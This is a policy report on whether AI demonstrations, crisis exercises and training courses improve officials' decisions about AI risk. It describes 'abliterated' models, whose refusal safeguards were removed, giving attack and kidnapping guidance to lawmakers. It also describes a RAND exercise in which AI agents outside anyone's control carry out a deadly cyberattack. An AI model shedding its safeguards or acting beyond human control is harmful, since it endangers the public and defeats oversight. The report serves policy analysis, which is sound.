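On 22 April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives tried AI models that would answer almost anything. NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, ran the session with the House Homeland Security Committee (NCITE, 2026). Some of the models were "abliterated", meaning somebody had disabled the part that makes them refuse dangerous requests.

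Nickel (2026), in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*, reports that the committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer "in under three seconds". Representative Gabe Evans said that the models also answered questions about making a nuclear bomb. Researchers showed that a model with its safeguards intact refused to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington, while an abliterated model, whose safeguards had been removed, gave step-by-step instructions.

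The members learned from the comparison that a company's safeguards don't protect anyone from a model whose safeguards have been removed. They didn't learn how dangerous the answers were. For that, someone would have had to check whether the instructions were correct and whether a search engine could have supplied them, and the public accounts don't mention either check. The nuclear question is an especially poor guide to danger, because the hardest part of making a bomb is getting the enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply.

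Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that the session gave members new urgency about regulating AI. It is harder to find a decision that followed. When Representative Ted Lieu proposed a bill with fines of up to $20 million a day, his office linked it to an actual hack involving OpenAI's models. One bill doesn't prove much, but real incidents may well influence legislation more than demonstrations do.

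Anthropic gave the same committee a live demonstration of Mythos in May. According to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026), members saw how the model finds and reasons through software vulnerabilities. An aide who attended said the demonstration reinforced the urgency of giving federal agencies access to the most advanced American models. That conclusion may be sensible, but it also suits Anthropic, which sells such a model and was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

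Advocacy groups also demonstrate AI models to policymakers. In February 2025, the Center for AI Policy announced a hands-on exhibition at the House, with live examples from research groups, in *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress*. An organisation that wants more regulation has as much reason to pick alarming examples as a company has to pick impressive ones.

A large change of opinion after an AI demonstration doesn't show that people have learned to judge risk well. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and two-sided conversation about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe, if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70% without anyone needing to use a model. The people who knew least about the subject changed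 their estimates most. In contrast, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found no clear effect when AI experts read articles about AI safety. Most legislators are probably more like the Harvard audience than the experts, so a demonstration could easily change their minds even if it wasn't representative.

### Testing a model oneself

When officials test a model, unlike in everyday use, they choose a task in advance and check the result against some standard. No published study seems to follow officials who have done this to see whether their later decisions improve. But a small test by the Department for Business and Trade shows why checking matters.

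One study of Copilot observed 11 staff, six with the tool and five without, as they worked on four office tasks, and scored their work from 1 to 5. The Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in about 13 minutes instead of 42. They also made slides faster, but scored only 1.5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for people without Copilot. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis.

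With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results. But an official who noticed only how quickly the slides appeared would have got the wrong impression. In their diaries, users reported no clear change in how long slides took, so they hadn't recorded the speed accurately either.

### Crisis exercises

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises based on the International AI Safety Report. RAND Europe, UK AISI and the Canadian AI institute Mila developed them for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members whose government had backed FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials discussed what to do, and then learned that a competitor had released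 an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so any influence they had over FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They couldn't judge the model's danger without relying on its developer. They also had no review of which hospitals, power companies and other essential services were most exposed, so they couldn't decide whom to help first.

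Shamir and colleagues published these findings on 1 July, the day Fable came back online. The US government had just gone through a real dispute without a public threshold or a published assessment of its own, so the exercises seem to have identified real weaknesses. But the scenario made some conclusions likely, because its designers gave the officials no trustworthy way to evaluate the model, and one of the organisers was UK AISI, whose work includes evaluating models.

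RAND has run a larger programme in the United States. Girven counts 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 hours of play, and describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one scenario. Players act as the president's senior national security advisers for two hours, with no preparation. They first learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack.

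In all four runs, the players' response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter further aggression, but if they thought the AI agents were acting by themselves, they wanted China's help to contain them. It would be very hard to deter China and seek its help at the same time. The players therefore wanted a faster way to trace attacks, and measures that would help regardless of who was responsible, such as better defences for critical infrastructure.

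That lesson is useful to an official deciding what to fund. But only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials; the rest were analysts. Notetakers recorded what people said during the game, not what they did at work afterwards.

For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran a biological scenario ten times with 119 participants. The participants' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI was a "game changer" for biological weapons or only made existing threats somewhat worse. An exercise like this can show officials that they disagree on that question, but they would need laboratory evidence to settle it.

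CISA's exercises have the clearest link to a practical result. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) describes the first one, in which more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours responding to an attack on an AI system. After a second exercise, the agency planned to use the lessons in a playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA (2025) published the playbook in January 2025. It explains how companies can report AI security incidents, what protections they have when they do, and what the agency will do with the information.

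Publishing a procedure is an actual decision, but the playbook is voluntary. CISA listed OpenAI as a participant in one of the exercises, yet the breach by OpenAI's agent in Australia was still reported slowly.

Officials may also learn to use exercises for their own purposes. DGAP, a German foreign policy think tank, designed an exercise to help EU diplomats face a subject it thought was taboo, but found that the diplomats had been looking for an excuse to discuss it (DGAP, 2021). It warns that the more routine such exercises become, the more policymakers use them to reinforce their existing aims. Having colleagues compete against one another also reinforced old biases.

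### The argument from practical knowledge

The case for hands-on experience rests on three premises:

1. Written risk assessments leave out practical knowledge that officials need.
2. Officials gain this knowledge by using AI models.
3. Officials who have it make better decisions about risk.

Using AI models can teach officials some things that written assessments may not convey. An assessment can state that a model makes mistakes without conveying how convincing they look, or that safeguards exist without showing how easily a user can get past them. People who have never used an AI assistant may also lack basic knowledge about it. At the Department for Business and Trade, staff without Copilot weren't sure what it could do for them, and one wondered whether it was always listening in the background, like a smart speaker.

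However, much of what assessments leave out has little to do with using AI. The health official deciding whether to patch hospital software could use Copilot for years without learning how likely an attack is or how much patching would help.

The second premise depends on whether users can tell when the model is wrong. An official who asks for a summary of a report she has read can spot an invented figure. If she asks how to grow a virus, she probably can't tell good advice from nonsense, and she shouldn't test it. She therefore learns little about biological risk from how well a model handles office tasks, and not much more about hacking. She may even miss a danger that affects her directly. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI found that chatbots can change people's political opinions, and a person whose opinion has shifted may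 not realise that a chatbot caused it.

An official's experience with AI models could also be out of date. When Anthropic showed Mythos to Congress, the public couldn't use it, and anyone who had judged AI by the Copilot of 2024 would have badly underestimated what models could do to a network. The best way for her to address this is to test an older public model and a newer one on the same task. This gives her some idea of how fast models are improving, but professional testers with access to unreleased models have to assess what those models can do.

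Better design can largely solve the problem of single vivid cases. If a model breaks into a system once in front of an audience, the presenter should say how many times it has tried and what happened when people used ordinary tools or an older model. This also makes it harder for an interested party to mislead the audience. Legislators could go further and choose the tasks themselves, or ask a government agency to present the model. The vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, for example, told Politico that the general who leads the NSA, not Mythos's developer, had briefed him and the chair on the model.

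The third premise has the least evidence. Using AI seems to make people more positive about it, but they could be losing an exaggerated fear or becoming complacent. To tell which, researchers would need to compare users' predictions with what later happened. Power to Persuade's *Senior public servants think GenAI will boost productivity* reports that senior officials from 22 Australian agencies disagreed widely about AI, and some thought it fundamentally unsuitable for policy work. Some of these officials must therefore be wrong, regardless of how much experience they have.

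Using AI models most plausibly improves officials' judgement of risk when the decision concerns the same kind of work they have used the models for. An official who has seen an assistant make errors in a spreadsheet can better judge whether her department should use it for statistics. Many officials who buy AI tools could draw on this kind of experience. In a survey reported by Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise* (2025), more than 40% of UK public servants in finance, transformation and digital jobs had encountered errors caused by generative AI at work. Everyday use is poor preparation for deciding whether to restrict a model because it might help somebody make a weapon.

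### An illustration: testing one claim in a day

The following session is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. The head of cybersecurity for a national health service has read that an AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in a contest. She wants to know how much AI adds to the scanner her staff already use. If it adds a lot, she will pay for a three-month trial in which a model checks the software hospitals use to book appointments.

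A week earlier, an engineer wrote some small programs and planted 20 flaws in them. Because the programs are new, no model can have been trained on the answers. The test computer is not connected to any hospital's network.

Before the session starts, she writes down how many flaws she expects each tool to find. She also gives a 60% probability that the current model will find at least five more flaws than the scanner does, and commits to funding the trial if it does. Writing this down stops her from deciding afterwards that she had expected the result.

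In the morning, her team runs three tools on the same programs with the same time limit: the scanner, a year-old model, and a current model. She prompts the models herself, so she sees where they get stuck and how confident their reports of nonexistent flaws sound. In the afternoon, a second engineer marks the three lists of reported flaws without knowing which tool produced each one.

| Tool | Flaws she expected it to find | Flaws it found | False alarms |
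|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 8 | 9 | 31 |
| Year-old model | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Current model | 14 | 16 | 6 |

The current model found eight flaws that the scanner missed, and the scanner found one that the model missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, so the model is probably better at this task. It is less certain that the current model is better than the older one. It found seven flaws that the older model missed but missed two that the older model found, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 18% of the time if the two models were equally good.

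She can score her forecast by squaring the difference between the probability she gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. She gave 60% and the event occurred, so her score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. One good score could be luck, so she should track her scores over a few dozen forecasts.

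The result meets the condition she set, so she funds the trial. She also keeps the scanner, because it found a flaw that the better model missed. She still doesn't know how likely an attack on her hospitals is, or whether flaws in the booking software are as easy to find as the ones her engineer planted.

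## What have training and certification programmes for officials achieved?

Governments have put hundreds of thousands of officials through AI courses, but the organisers have mostly recorded only how many took part. The best evidence that a course can change officials' decisions comes from a trial in Pakistan that taught econometrics (using statistics to work out what causes what) rather than AI.

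A course can reach officials, teach them something, change how they work, and improve their decisions, but achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the next. An official can finish an AI course without learning anything, or learn a lot and keep working as before. Many providers instead report whether participants liked the course or feel more confident, though officials can feel confident and still be wrong.

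| Programme | Aim | Highest level measured |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI Campus | General AI literacy | People reached |
| Compulsory course in the United Arab Emirates | General AI literacy | People reached |
| US training under the AI Training Act | AI literacy for buyers | People reached |
| UK Digital Excellence Programme | Digital and AI literacy for leaders | Behaviour, by participants' own account |
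| UK AI Accelerator | Technical skill | Knowledge, through final projects |
| AI governance certificate | Governance knowledge | Knowledge, through an exam |
| TechCongress and Horizon fellowships | Placing experts in government | People placed |
| Econometrics course in Pakistan | Judging evidence | Decisions changed, and perhaps improved |

### General AI literacy

The Government AI Campus is a set of free online courses and events from Apolitical, a company that trains public servants. In May, Apolitical (2026) announced that the Campus had trained 500,000 people in 163 countries. Nearly 200,000 were in Rwanda, which made the introductory course compulsory for its entire public service, and another 100,000 took it through India's government training platform. At least 76% of the Rwandan trainees, about 150,000 people or three in ten of the worldwide total, were frontline workers, who probably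 have little say over which AI systems their government buys or restricts.

The total may also be too high, because the 2026 announcement doesn't define "trained". An earlier figure of 100,000, in Apolitical's *The Government AI Campus In Action* (2025), included everyone who had visited the site to use Campus material, while about 62,000 people had enrolled in a course.

The cost per person is low. In 2024 Google's charitable arm, Google.org, gave $5 million to help train a million civil servants, according to Apolitical. If the Campus reaches that target, the grant will come to $5 per trainee, not counting other funders' money or the officials' time.

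The introductory course explains what AI can and can't do, and its main benefits and risks in public service. Another course, with material from Stanford University, covers in more depth how AI works and how governments regulate it. These are sensible subjects for someone about to use an AI assistant at work, but they would be much less help to an official deciding whether a jailbreak is serious enough to justify withdrawing a model.

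Apolitical's evidence of results comes from participants' opinions. It reports that 75% feel more confident using AI, and that 84% agreed the Campus had made them more effective at their jobs. More than 10,000 people answered the question about effectiveness, but they could be as few as 2% of everyone trained, and people who enjoyed a course are more likely to fill in its survey. Apolitical also found that confident public servants use AI more often, but their confidence could be either a cause or a result of using it.

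Apolitical's 2025 report also includes success stories, such as that of a Kenyan man who took a Campus course and then ran sessions for young public servants, many of whom feared that AI would take their jobs. The report gives the share who changed their minds as 40%, while he says it was half or more. Neither figure measures whether their new views were more accurate.

The United Arab Emirates has made the same introductory course compulsory for more than 54,000 federal staff. Two months after the launch, 50.5% of those enrolled had finished it, according to Apolitical's *How the UAE government made AI training mandatory*. The completion rate shows that a government can reach its workforce quickly, but it doesn't show what the staff learned. Making a course compulsory for everybody at once makes its effects harder to measure, because it leaves no untrained colleagues for comparison. The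 government could have avoided this by starting with a random half of its ministries.

The best argument for these courses is that officials already use AI, often without any training. In Apolitical's polls of its own community, the share using generative AI at work rose from 59% in June 2024 to 82% in July 2025, but only 25% had received AI training by then. A cheap course could pay for itself if it stopped a few people from pasting confidential files into a public chatbot. A government could check for this benefit by counting such mistakes before and after the course.

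In the United States, the AI Training Act of October 2022 required the White House budget office to set up AI training for federal staff who buy and manage technology. The training must cover how AI works, what it could do for the government, risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and ways to reduce them. The office must update the material at least every two years. Thousands of federal employees have signed up for courses that the General Services Administration runs with universities.

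The act also requires the budget office to measure participation and collect feedback. It doesn't require anyone to check what participants learned or whether they bought better systems afterwards. Purchasing would be a good place to look for an effect, because agencies keep records of their contracts. An auditor could check, for example, whether trained buyers asked more vendors for test results on work like the agency's own.

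The EU has gone further by making AI literacy a legal duty. Article 4 of the AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, originally required companies and public bodies that develop or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The level required depended on what the staff already knew, how they would use the system and whom it might affect, so a caseworker ranking housing applications would need different training from a colleague using AI to edit emails. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that it and national governments should encourage organisations to train their staff instead of requiring them to. Neither version requires employers to show that training improved their staff's decisions.

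### What trials of civil-service courses have found

Britain has tested another Apolitical programme much more rigorously. The Digital Excellence Programme is a set of online modules for senior civil servants, including one called "Building AI Confidence in Government". The Cabinet Office paid a consultancy, ICF, to run a pilot trial that randomly assigned participants to take three of the modules immediately or wait.

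The Cabinet Office's *Summary Report of the Digital Excellence Programme Pilot Randomised Control Trial* gives results for 115 people, 47 of whom had taken the training. The trained group averaged 153.9 on a questionnaire about their attitudes, behaviour and intentions, compared with 144.8 for those still waiting to take it. The averages on the AI part were 51.6 and 48.2 respectively. The trained group didn't report being any more productive.

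This evidence is better than the Campus surveys because of the lottery, but it has some weaknesses. Participants rated themselves, and a course can teach people which answers sound good. Of the 158 volunteers, 43 never answered the final survey. If the lottery split the volunteers about evenly, roughly 32 of those 43 were in the trained group and only 11 in the waiting group. Those who stayed to the end of the training may have been the keenest, which would make it look more effective than it was. All but one of the participants came from the Fast Stream, a civil-service development programme, or from schemes for accelerated development, so the results may not apply to other civil servants. The Cabinet Office's *Evaluation of the Digital Excellence Programme for senior leaders* (2025) describes the results as "not definitive".

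Participants' comments may be more useful than the scores. Only 45% said they had been able to practise at work what they had learned, and 32% said they had been able to discuss the course with other learners. Some wanted an update to the AI module, which dated from 2023.

A second British trial found that training raised officials' confidence but did not clearly improve their knowledge. The Evaluation Academy teaches government analysts to train their colleagues in policy evaluation. According to the Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy* (2025), a lottery gave 63 of 118 civil servants places on a five-day course in July 2025. Their confidence in delivering training rose by about one point on a five-point scale, and they gained an average of eight contacts across government. They also did better on a 27-question knowledge test, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

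The Academy may still have taught its participants something. They already knew a lot about evaluation, so they had less to learn, and the comparison could easily have missed a smaller but useful gain. With groups of this size, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary) or more. The Digital Excellence trial had about as many participants, so it could also easily have missed a gain in productivity. The lack of evidence for a benefit in these two cases isn't good evidence that the benefit is zero. For the AI Campus and the Emirati course, nobody appears to have run a comparison that could show whether there was a benefit.

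Larger studies in Latin America and the Caribbean suggest that officials can learn a good deal from a short online course. *Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026) reports a trial of a course on behavioural economics, which studies how people's decisions depart from strict rationality. A lottery decided whether officials took a seven-question test before or after the course. Those tested afterwards scored 0.87 standard deviations higher, so the average official who had taken the course would have outscored about four in five of those who hadn't. In an earlier study of such a course, Rojas and Scartascini (2024) found that the effect ranged from nothing to 34 percentage points depending on the question. Participants did best on a question whose material the lectures had covered directly, which suggests that they paid attention, but also that the results depend heavily on the choice of questions.

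Neither result shows that the officials designed better policies. A review for the UK government found a similar pattern in wider research on civil servants and comparable professions. Training tended to help, particularly with skills, but the studies were too few and inconsistent to show what works best.

The UK is training its whole civil service despite this thin basis for doing so. In October 2025 it launched an AI programme for all civil servants as part of One Big Thing, an annual learning campaign, according to the Government Digital Service. In the 2023 campaign, on data skills, civil servants were asked to do seven hours of learning, according to the UK government's *OBT Evaluation Report*.

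Staff time is probably the largest cost of such a campaign. If 400,000 civil servants each spent seven hours on AI training, the total would be 2.8 million hours, or about 1,700 years of full-time work. The training could still be worthwhile, because if it saved each person two minutes a week, it would make up for those hours in about four years. But a government committing that much staff time could reasonably fund an evaluation of whether the course works.

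### Technical skill

The UK's AI Accelerator is much smaller and more demanding. It retrains public servants for technical jobs, for example turning data analysts into data scientists. Government Transformation's *Government Digital Service expands public sector AI training programme* reports that 49 people in two cohorts had completed it about a year after it began in March 2025. The most recent graduates' final projects covered subjects such as chatbots and systems that let a model look up documents before it answers.

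A finished project is better evidence of skill than a survey answer, because other people can inspect it. The organisers haven't published marks for the projects or said how many of the tools were later used by departments. One participant called the course "one of the most rewarding learning experiences" since joining the civil service. The Northern Ireland Statistics and Research Agency's decision to pay for its own cohort is a more telling sign, since the agency presumably saw some value in the course.

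Graduates of the Accelerator could help with some decisions in this field. For example, a department with its own data scientist can test a vendor's system on real casework before buying it.

### Experts placed in government

A government can temporarily bring in people who already understand the technology instead of training officials. TechCongress has placed more than 100 technologists as fellows with members and committees of the US Congress since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with expertise in AI and other emerging technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years.

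Unlike a three-hour course, a fellow can answer a question on the day it comes up. In June, four members of the House wrote to the commerce secretary about Fable and asked whether other public models had the same capability. Someone who understands how testers compare models is more likely to think of that question and to notice if the reply is evasive.

It is hard to tell how much difference fellows make. Programmes can count the fellows they place and those who stay in government, but neither number measures the fellows' effect on policy. A bill that a fellow helped to write might have been just as good without her, because offices that ask for a technologist already care about technology. If more offices wanted fellows than the programmes could supply, assigning fellows by lottery would allow a fair comparison between offices with and without them.

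Horizon received much of its early money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Critics argued in 2023 that Horizon's fellows would steer Congress towards the funder's priorities. Horizon said it doesn't direct its fellows' work. Even so, an office with only one technical adviser has nobody to check that person's advice, whatever the adviser's views.

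Members of Congress and their staff can also take short courses, such as the AI boot camps Stanford University has run for congressional staff, which last a few days. In autumn 2023, senators held nine private forums with company executives, researchers and campaigners, and four senators published a plan for AI policy the following May. The forums may have improved the plan, but nobody can say by how much without knowing what the senators would have written otherwise.

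### What a certificate shows

One of the best-known certificates in AI governance is the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Its exam has 100 multiple-choice questions on the basics of AI, the laws and standards that apply to it, and how organisations should govern the systems they build or use. Some questions describe a situation, but candidates don't have to make a decision of their own and defend it. There seem to be no published studies of whether certificate holders go on to do better work.

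AI CERTs, a training company, sells a certificate for policymakers. Its brochure, *AI+ Policy Maker Practitioner* (2026), lists eight modules, from an introduction to AI to the future of AI policy. The module on risk and security, the most relevant to this report, covers attacks on AI systems, ways to manage risks from development to use, and how to respond to incidents.

The brochure doesn't inspire much confidence in the course. Its description of the module "Legal and Regulatory Frameworks for AI" is about using AI to manage project risks. The brochure gives a growth rate of 14.1% for the United Kingdom in the text but for Australia in the chart beside it. The certificate is also for entrepreneurs, company managers and data scientists, so it can't cover in much depth the decisions that only officials make.

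Passing an exam is better evidence of ability when fewer unsuitable candidates also pass. Suppose that 30% of candidates could handle a real AI risk decision well, and that 90% of them pass the exam (these figures are invented). If 60% of the other candidates also pass, only 39% of certificate holders could handle the decision well, compared with 30% of candidates chosen at random. If only 20% of the others pass, the figure rises to 66%. An exam that tests memory tends to pass people who know the law but can't apply it under pressure.

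A better exam could use a real case, such as the flaw in Fable. Candidates might get both sides' accounts and 90 minutes to decide what the government should do, what evidence would change their minds and when they would review the decision. Examiners could check whether candidates asked what weaker models could do on the same tasks, and whether they distinguished a gap in a safeguard from the harm someone could do through it, even if the examiners disagreed about the right answer. This would cost more to mark than a multiple-choice test, and examiners would need practice to mark it consistently.

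### Teaching econometrics in Pakistan

The trial with the strongest evidence on decisions tested training in econometrics, not AI. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) describe it in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*. They worked with an academy that prepares Pakistan's top civil servants. They call the participants deputy ministers, but these were new recruits who had just passed an exam that admits about 200 of 15,000 candidates a year. Their future jobs include making policy and advising ministers.

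In October 2020, each recruit chose between *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to working out cause and effect with randomised trials and other methods, and *Mindsight*, a self-help book that served as a placebo. A lottery then assigned each person a book, with better odds of getting the one they had chosen. The researchers accounted for those choices in their analysis so that they didn't simply compare people who like statistics with people who don't.

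Members of both groups wrote one essay of about 1,500 words summarising their book and another on how they would apply it in their jobs. The following March, they watched a lecture by one of the book's authors and discussed it, and the writers of the best essays won vouchers worth up to $150. The workshop counted for 5% of their graduation requirements, which could affect their later postings.

In May 2021, about six months after the books went out, the recruits had to choose between funding computer labs and funding deworming (treating children for intestinal worms) for schools in a small town in Balochistan. They first estimated how much deworming would raise the children's earnings 20 years later, and guessed about 5% on average. Then they read a short summary of a randomised trial that had found a 13% rise in hourly earnings, and chose again.

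The recruits who had studied econometrics moved their estimates towards 13%, and the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. Those who changed their choice had started with estimates below 13%, as one would expect if they were responding to the evidence. The placebo group hardly changed its estimates, which is surprising because the Brazilian officials in Hjort and colleagues' experiment moved theirs about a third of the way towards a new result without any training.

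The econometrics group was also willing to spend about four times as much public money on a randomised trial as the placebo group, and a third less on correlational data on schools with and without deworming. The training didn't affect how much they would pay for a senior official's advice. In the academy's own assessments, they scored 0.8 standard deviations higher in research methods and 0.5 higher in public policy.

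The recruits may have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted. Mehmood and colleagues tried to guard against this by recommending the computer labs to everyone just before they chose. But recruits who had spent months writing graded essays in praise of randomised trials could still guess which policy the organisers preferred.

The recruits' later actions in their official jobs are therefore more convincing evidence. A year after the training, those who had studied econometrics were twice as likely to recommend funding for deworming, and the amount they recommended tripled, as Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) reported in slides also titled *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*. The training made no difference to requests to renovate schools or orphanages, which the trial summary hadn't mentioned. These were all requests to the finance ministry rather than final spending decisions,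 but they affected the officials' reputations.

The result would be stronger if the researchers had committed to an analysis plan in advance. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) entered the trial in a public registry only in December 2022, more than a year after publishing their first results. That left them free to choose which outcomes to emphasise. The sample was also small. Mehmood and colleagues calculated that 200 people were enough to detect effects of 0.23 standard deviations, but a simple comparison of two equal groups could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or larger. Their figure could be right only if exam scores and other background information explained about two thirds of the variation in outcomes between people. The main effects are well above both thresholds, so the small sample is more of a problem for the minor results.

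It is less clear whether the officials made better decisions. The trial behind the 13% figure took place in a part of Kenya where worm infections were very common, and researchers have argued for years about how much mass deworming achieves elsewhere. If few children in the Balochistan town have worms, deworming would help them much less. Officials who learn to trust randomised trials also have to learn to check whether the results apply to their own case.

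### Would the same training help with AI risk?

Some of this training would probably help officials read AI risk assessments. An official who understands comparison groups, told that an AI system found 77% of the planted flaws, would ask how many an ordinary scanner would have found. She would also be less likely to take the biology trial with 153 novices as proof that AI gave them no help.

But the Pakistani recruits had an unusually easy case, with a clear estimate from a long-running trial and a choice between two policies of similar cost. Officials who must decide about a frontier model seldom have either. Most of their evidence comes from capability tests, incident reports and expert opinion, and nobody can run a randomised trial of a model's worldwide release. An official who learned to ignore everything except randomised trials would ignore most warnings about AI, including some good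 ones. A course for these officials would have to teach them how to weigh weaker evidence when they can't wait for better.

The setting would also be hard to reproduce. The recruits were at the start of their careers, their grades mattered, and about 90% of them took part. A senior official taking a voluntary online course has less time and less reason to try. Mehmood and colleagues say other researchers need to repeat the experiment before anyone assumes effects of the same size elsewhere.

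The researchers have begun a second experiment with 230 Pakistani tax officers. Half of them received a summary of a randomised trial showing that reminder letters increase tax payments, and the other half received a study that showed only a correlation. This should show whether trained officials can tell strong evidence from weak, or just respond more to any study they see. The outcomes include the letters sent and the tax collected, so they could also measure whether the officers' decisions increased revenue. They had collected the data but not analysed it by January 2023.

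*Training Public Servants in Government Analytics to Improve Government Administration* (2025) describes a World Bank trial, planned for October 2025 to December 2026, of an online course for public servants. The course is about using data to run government, not AI risk.

Econometrics training goes out of date more slowly than most AI courses. The UK's AI module needed replacing within about two years, and a lesson on what models can do may go out of date even sooner. An official who learned in 2020 why a comparison group matters can still use that knowledge to assess a model released this month.
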